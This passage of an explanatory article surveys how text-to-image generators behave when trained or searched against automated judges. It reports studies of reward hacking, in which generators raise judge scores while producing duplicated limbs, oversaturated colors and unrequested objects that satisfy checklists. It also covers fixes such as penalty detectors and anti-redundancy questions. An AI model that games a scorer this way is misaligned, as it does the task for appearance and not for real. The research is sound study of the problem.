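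Ramesh and colleagues had also given the decoder the caption directly, through the same kind of text encoder as GLIDE's, hoping this would supply what CLIP missed. It helped little with binding attributes to objects. Generators can also fail at binding without any CLIP embedding. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE models with 300 million and 3.5 billion parameters on the same data, and the smaller one often failed at binding. A misplaced color in a picture from 2021 could therefore have come from a weak generator, a judge that scored the right and wrong arrangements almost equally, or both.

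Repeated and scattered objects seem to have been much less of a problem for DALL-E 2. Ramesh and colleagues discuss poor binding, misspelled writing and a lack of detail in complex scenes, but not repeated heads or boats. Raters found DALL-E 2's pictures about as realistic as GLIDE's, preferring DALL-E 2's 48.9 percent of the time. This fits the idea that repetition arises only when a search rewards it, while poor binding can arise without such a search. But DALL-E 2 also had a far better generator than BigGAN or VQGAN, and that alone might explain the difference.

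### Training a generator against newer judges

Today, developers often use a judge to train the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several pictures for each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes pictures like the better ones more likely. Like Tian and Ha's method, this usually needs only the judge's scores, but their effect accumulates over thousands of prompts. Each picture is limited to what the generator can make at the time, but that range can gradually drift during training.

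Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several judges. One was HPS, a version of CLIP retrained on human preferences. Another was Grounding DINO, which detects the objects named in a prompt. A third was ORM, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether a picture fits its text. Each judge's score rose during training, but other measures fell. When the judge was HPS, images scored lower on whether the right objects were present. When it was Grounding DINO or ORM, they scored lower on visual quality.

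Hong and colleagues describe some familiar faults in the pictures, such as duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Such faults occurred with every judge they tried, and also when they combined HPS with Grounding DINO. HPS also favored bright, oversaturated colors, as *Pref-GRPO* (2025) also found. In *Pref-GRPO*'s experiment, the HPS score kept rising while the pictures began to collapse at around step 160.

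To find out why the judges allowed such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts.

| Judge | Scored the sound picture higher | Tie | Scored the flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score (based on CLIP) | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward (based on BLIP) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
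| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward (multimodal language model) | 86 | 92 | 24 |

Most of these judges showed little preference between the flawed and unflawed pictures. HPS did barely better than chance, and Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70 percent of the pairs. An object detector can detect a cow whether it has four legs or six. Only Aesthetic Score tended to rate the flawed pictures higher.

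Hong and colleagues say that the generator exploits a loophole, but for most of the judges, their evidence shows only that training failed to remove artifacts. They built another judge, ArtifactReward, by refining the question that a multimodal model answers about unrealistic details, and it scored the picture without artifacts higher in 161 of the pairs. ArtifactReward's scores didn't meaningfully improve during training against the older judges. That doesn't show that the training produced the artifacts, because Janus-Pro may have drawn extra limbs from the start.

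Ratings from GPT-4o, an outside judge, were also mixed. It rated the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro as more realistic and more faithful to its prompts after training with any of these judges. For the seven-billion-parameter model, training with HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and faithfulness from 0.434 to 0.416, but training with HPS and Grounding DINO together raised both. Optimizing against an imperfect judge can evidently improve a weak generator but damage a better one.

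### Extra objects for a checklist

Stronger generators produce fewer extra limbs, so they show which other faults remain. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2, a generator with 32 billion parameters, for up to 150 steps of 1,152 pictures each. One of their judges was trained on about five million votes to predict people's preferences. Another was a multimodal model that answered a checklist averaging 18 questions about the prompt, such as whether an object was present and whether it had the right color.

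Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared the trained generator's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts from real users. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

| Judges used in training | Win rate according to Gemini | Win rate according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Preference, checklist and a check for unrequested content | 0.642 | 0.561 |

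Optimizing against the preference judge alone kept raising its score, but the pictures left out more and more of what the prompt asked for. The 2021 pictures had nearly the opposite problem, cramming in traces of everything. Optimizing against the checklist alone made the pictures lose detail, style and scenery.

Combining the two judges led to a fault more like the old one. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues explain that extra objects can make the requested ones easier to recognize. If a checklist includes whether toys are present, a second, more obvious toy makes a "yes" more likely, and the score doesn't penalize the addition. The many sailboats in CLIPDraw may have had a similar cause, although this judge, unlike CLIP, doesn't compare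 two embeddings. Any score that rewards evidence for the prompt without penalizing extra evidence can favor redundancy.

To discourage such additions, Ban and colleagues added questions about whether the picture was free of unrequested things. They used them only for prompts that called for strict adherence, because the questions otherwise stripped away harmless background detail. The result was clearly better in Gemini's evaluation but almost unchanged in GPT-5.4's. With a different preference judge in training, only GPT-5.4's evaluation showed a clear improvement. The questions therefore probably help, but how much is uncertain.

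Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled writing and a tendency toward photographs when the prompt specified another style. Both differ somewhat from the writing in the 2021 images, which often spelled words from the prompt and so could have raised CLIP's score directly.

They added detectors to the training process. When a detector finds one of these faults, it cancels any above-average preference score for that picture, but a picture without the fault gets no bonus. A bonus for clean pictures would be one more score to exploit. In their test, with Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 0.635 with canceling and 0.526 with a bonus.

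People also preferred the final generator, which scored 69 rating points higher than the original in blind comparisons by visitors to the Arena website. That implies winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. The preference judge had learned from votes on the same website, so these visitors are the audience it should suit best. Still, the votes came from people, and they show that training against several judges can produce a real improvement.

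Developers still guard against repetition and unwanted text. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes four separate judges. One checks for signs of artificial images, including small repeated patterns, and another penalizes any visible text when the prompt is incompatible with writing.

### Binding with judges that read the picture and text together

Misbinding seems to depend more on the judge and on the question it is asked. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) gives an example with two pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". Only one had the right arrangement, but the multimodal model Qwen3-VL rated the overall quality of both at exactly 0.848. A search guided by that rating would not have selected for the right arrangement. The paper reports that scores from specific questions, such as whether the tree partially hides the bench, distinguish such pictures.

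A judge can also check the arrangement without a list of questions. *Read It Back* (2026) shows a multimodal model a picture and measures the probability the model assigns to the original prompt. The model therefore scores the prompt's words in order and against the whole picture, instead of first reducing them to a single embedding. After training with this score, the generator BAGEL improved on instruction-following benchmarks. In the printed examples, it more often gave objects the right attributes, number and position, and in one it correctly placed a toy car on modeling clay.

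The method's developers chose these examples to illustrate its benefits. Even so, the examples show the opposite of what CLIP's near-ties suggested in 2021. When a judge scores the right arrangement higher, optimization can correct misbinding, so the generator doesn't have to get the colors right by luck.
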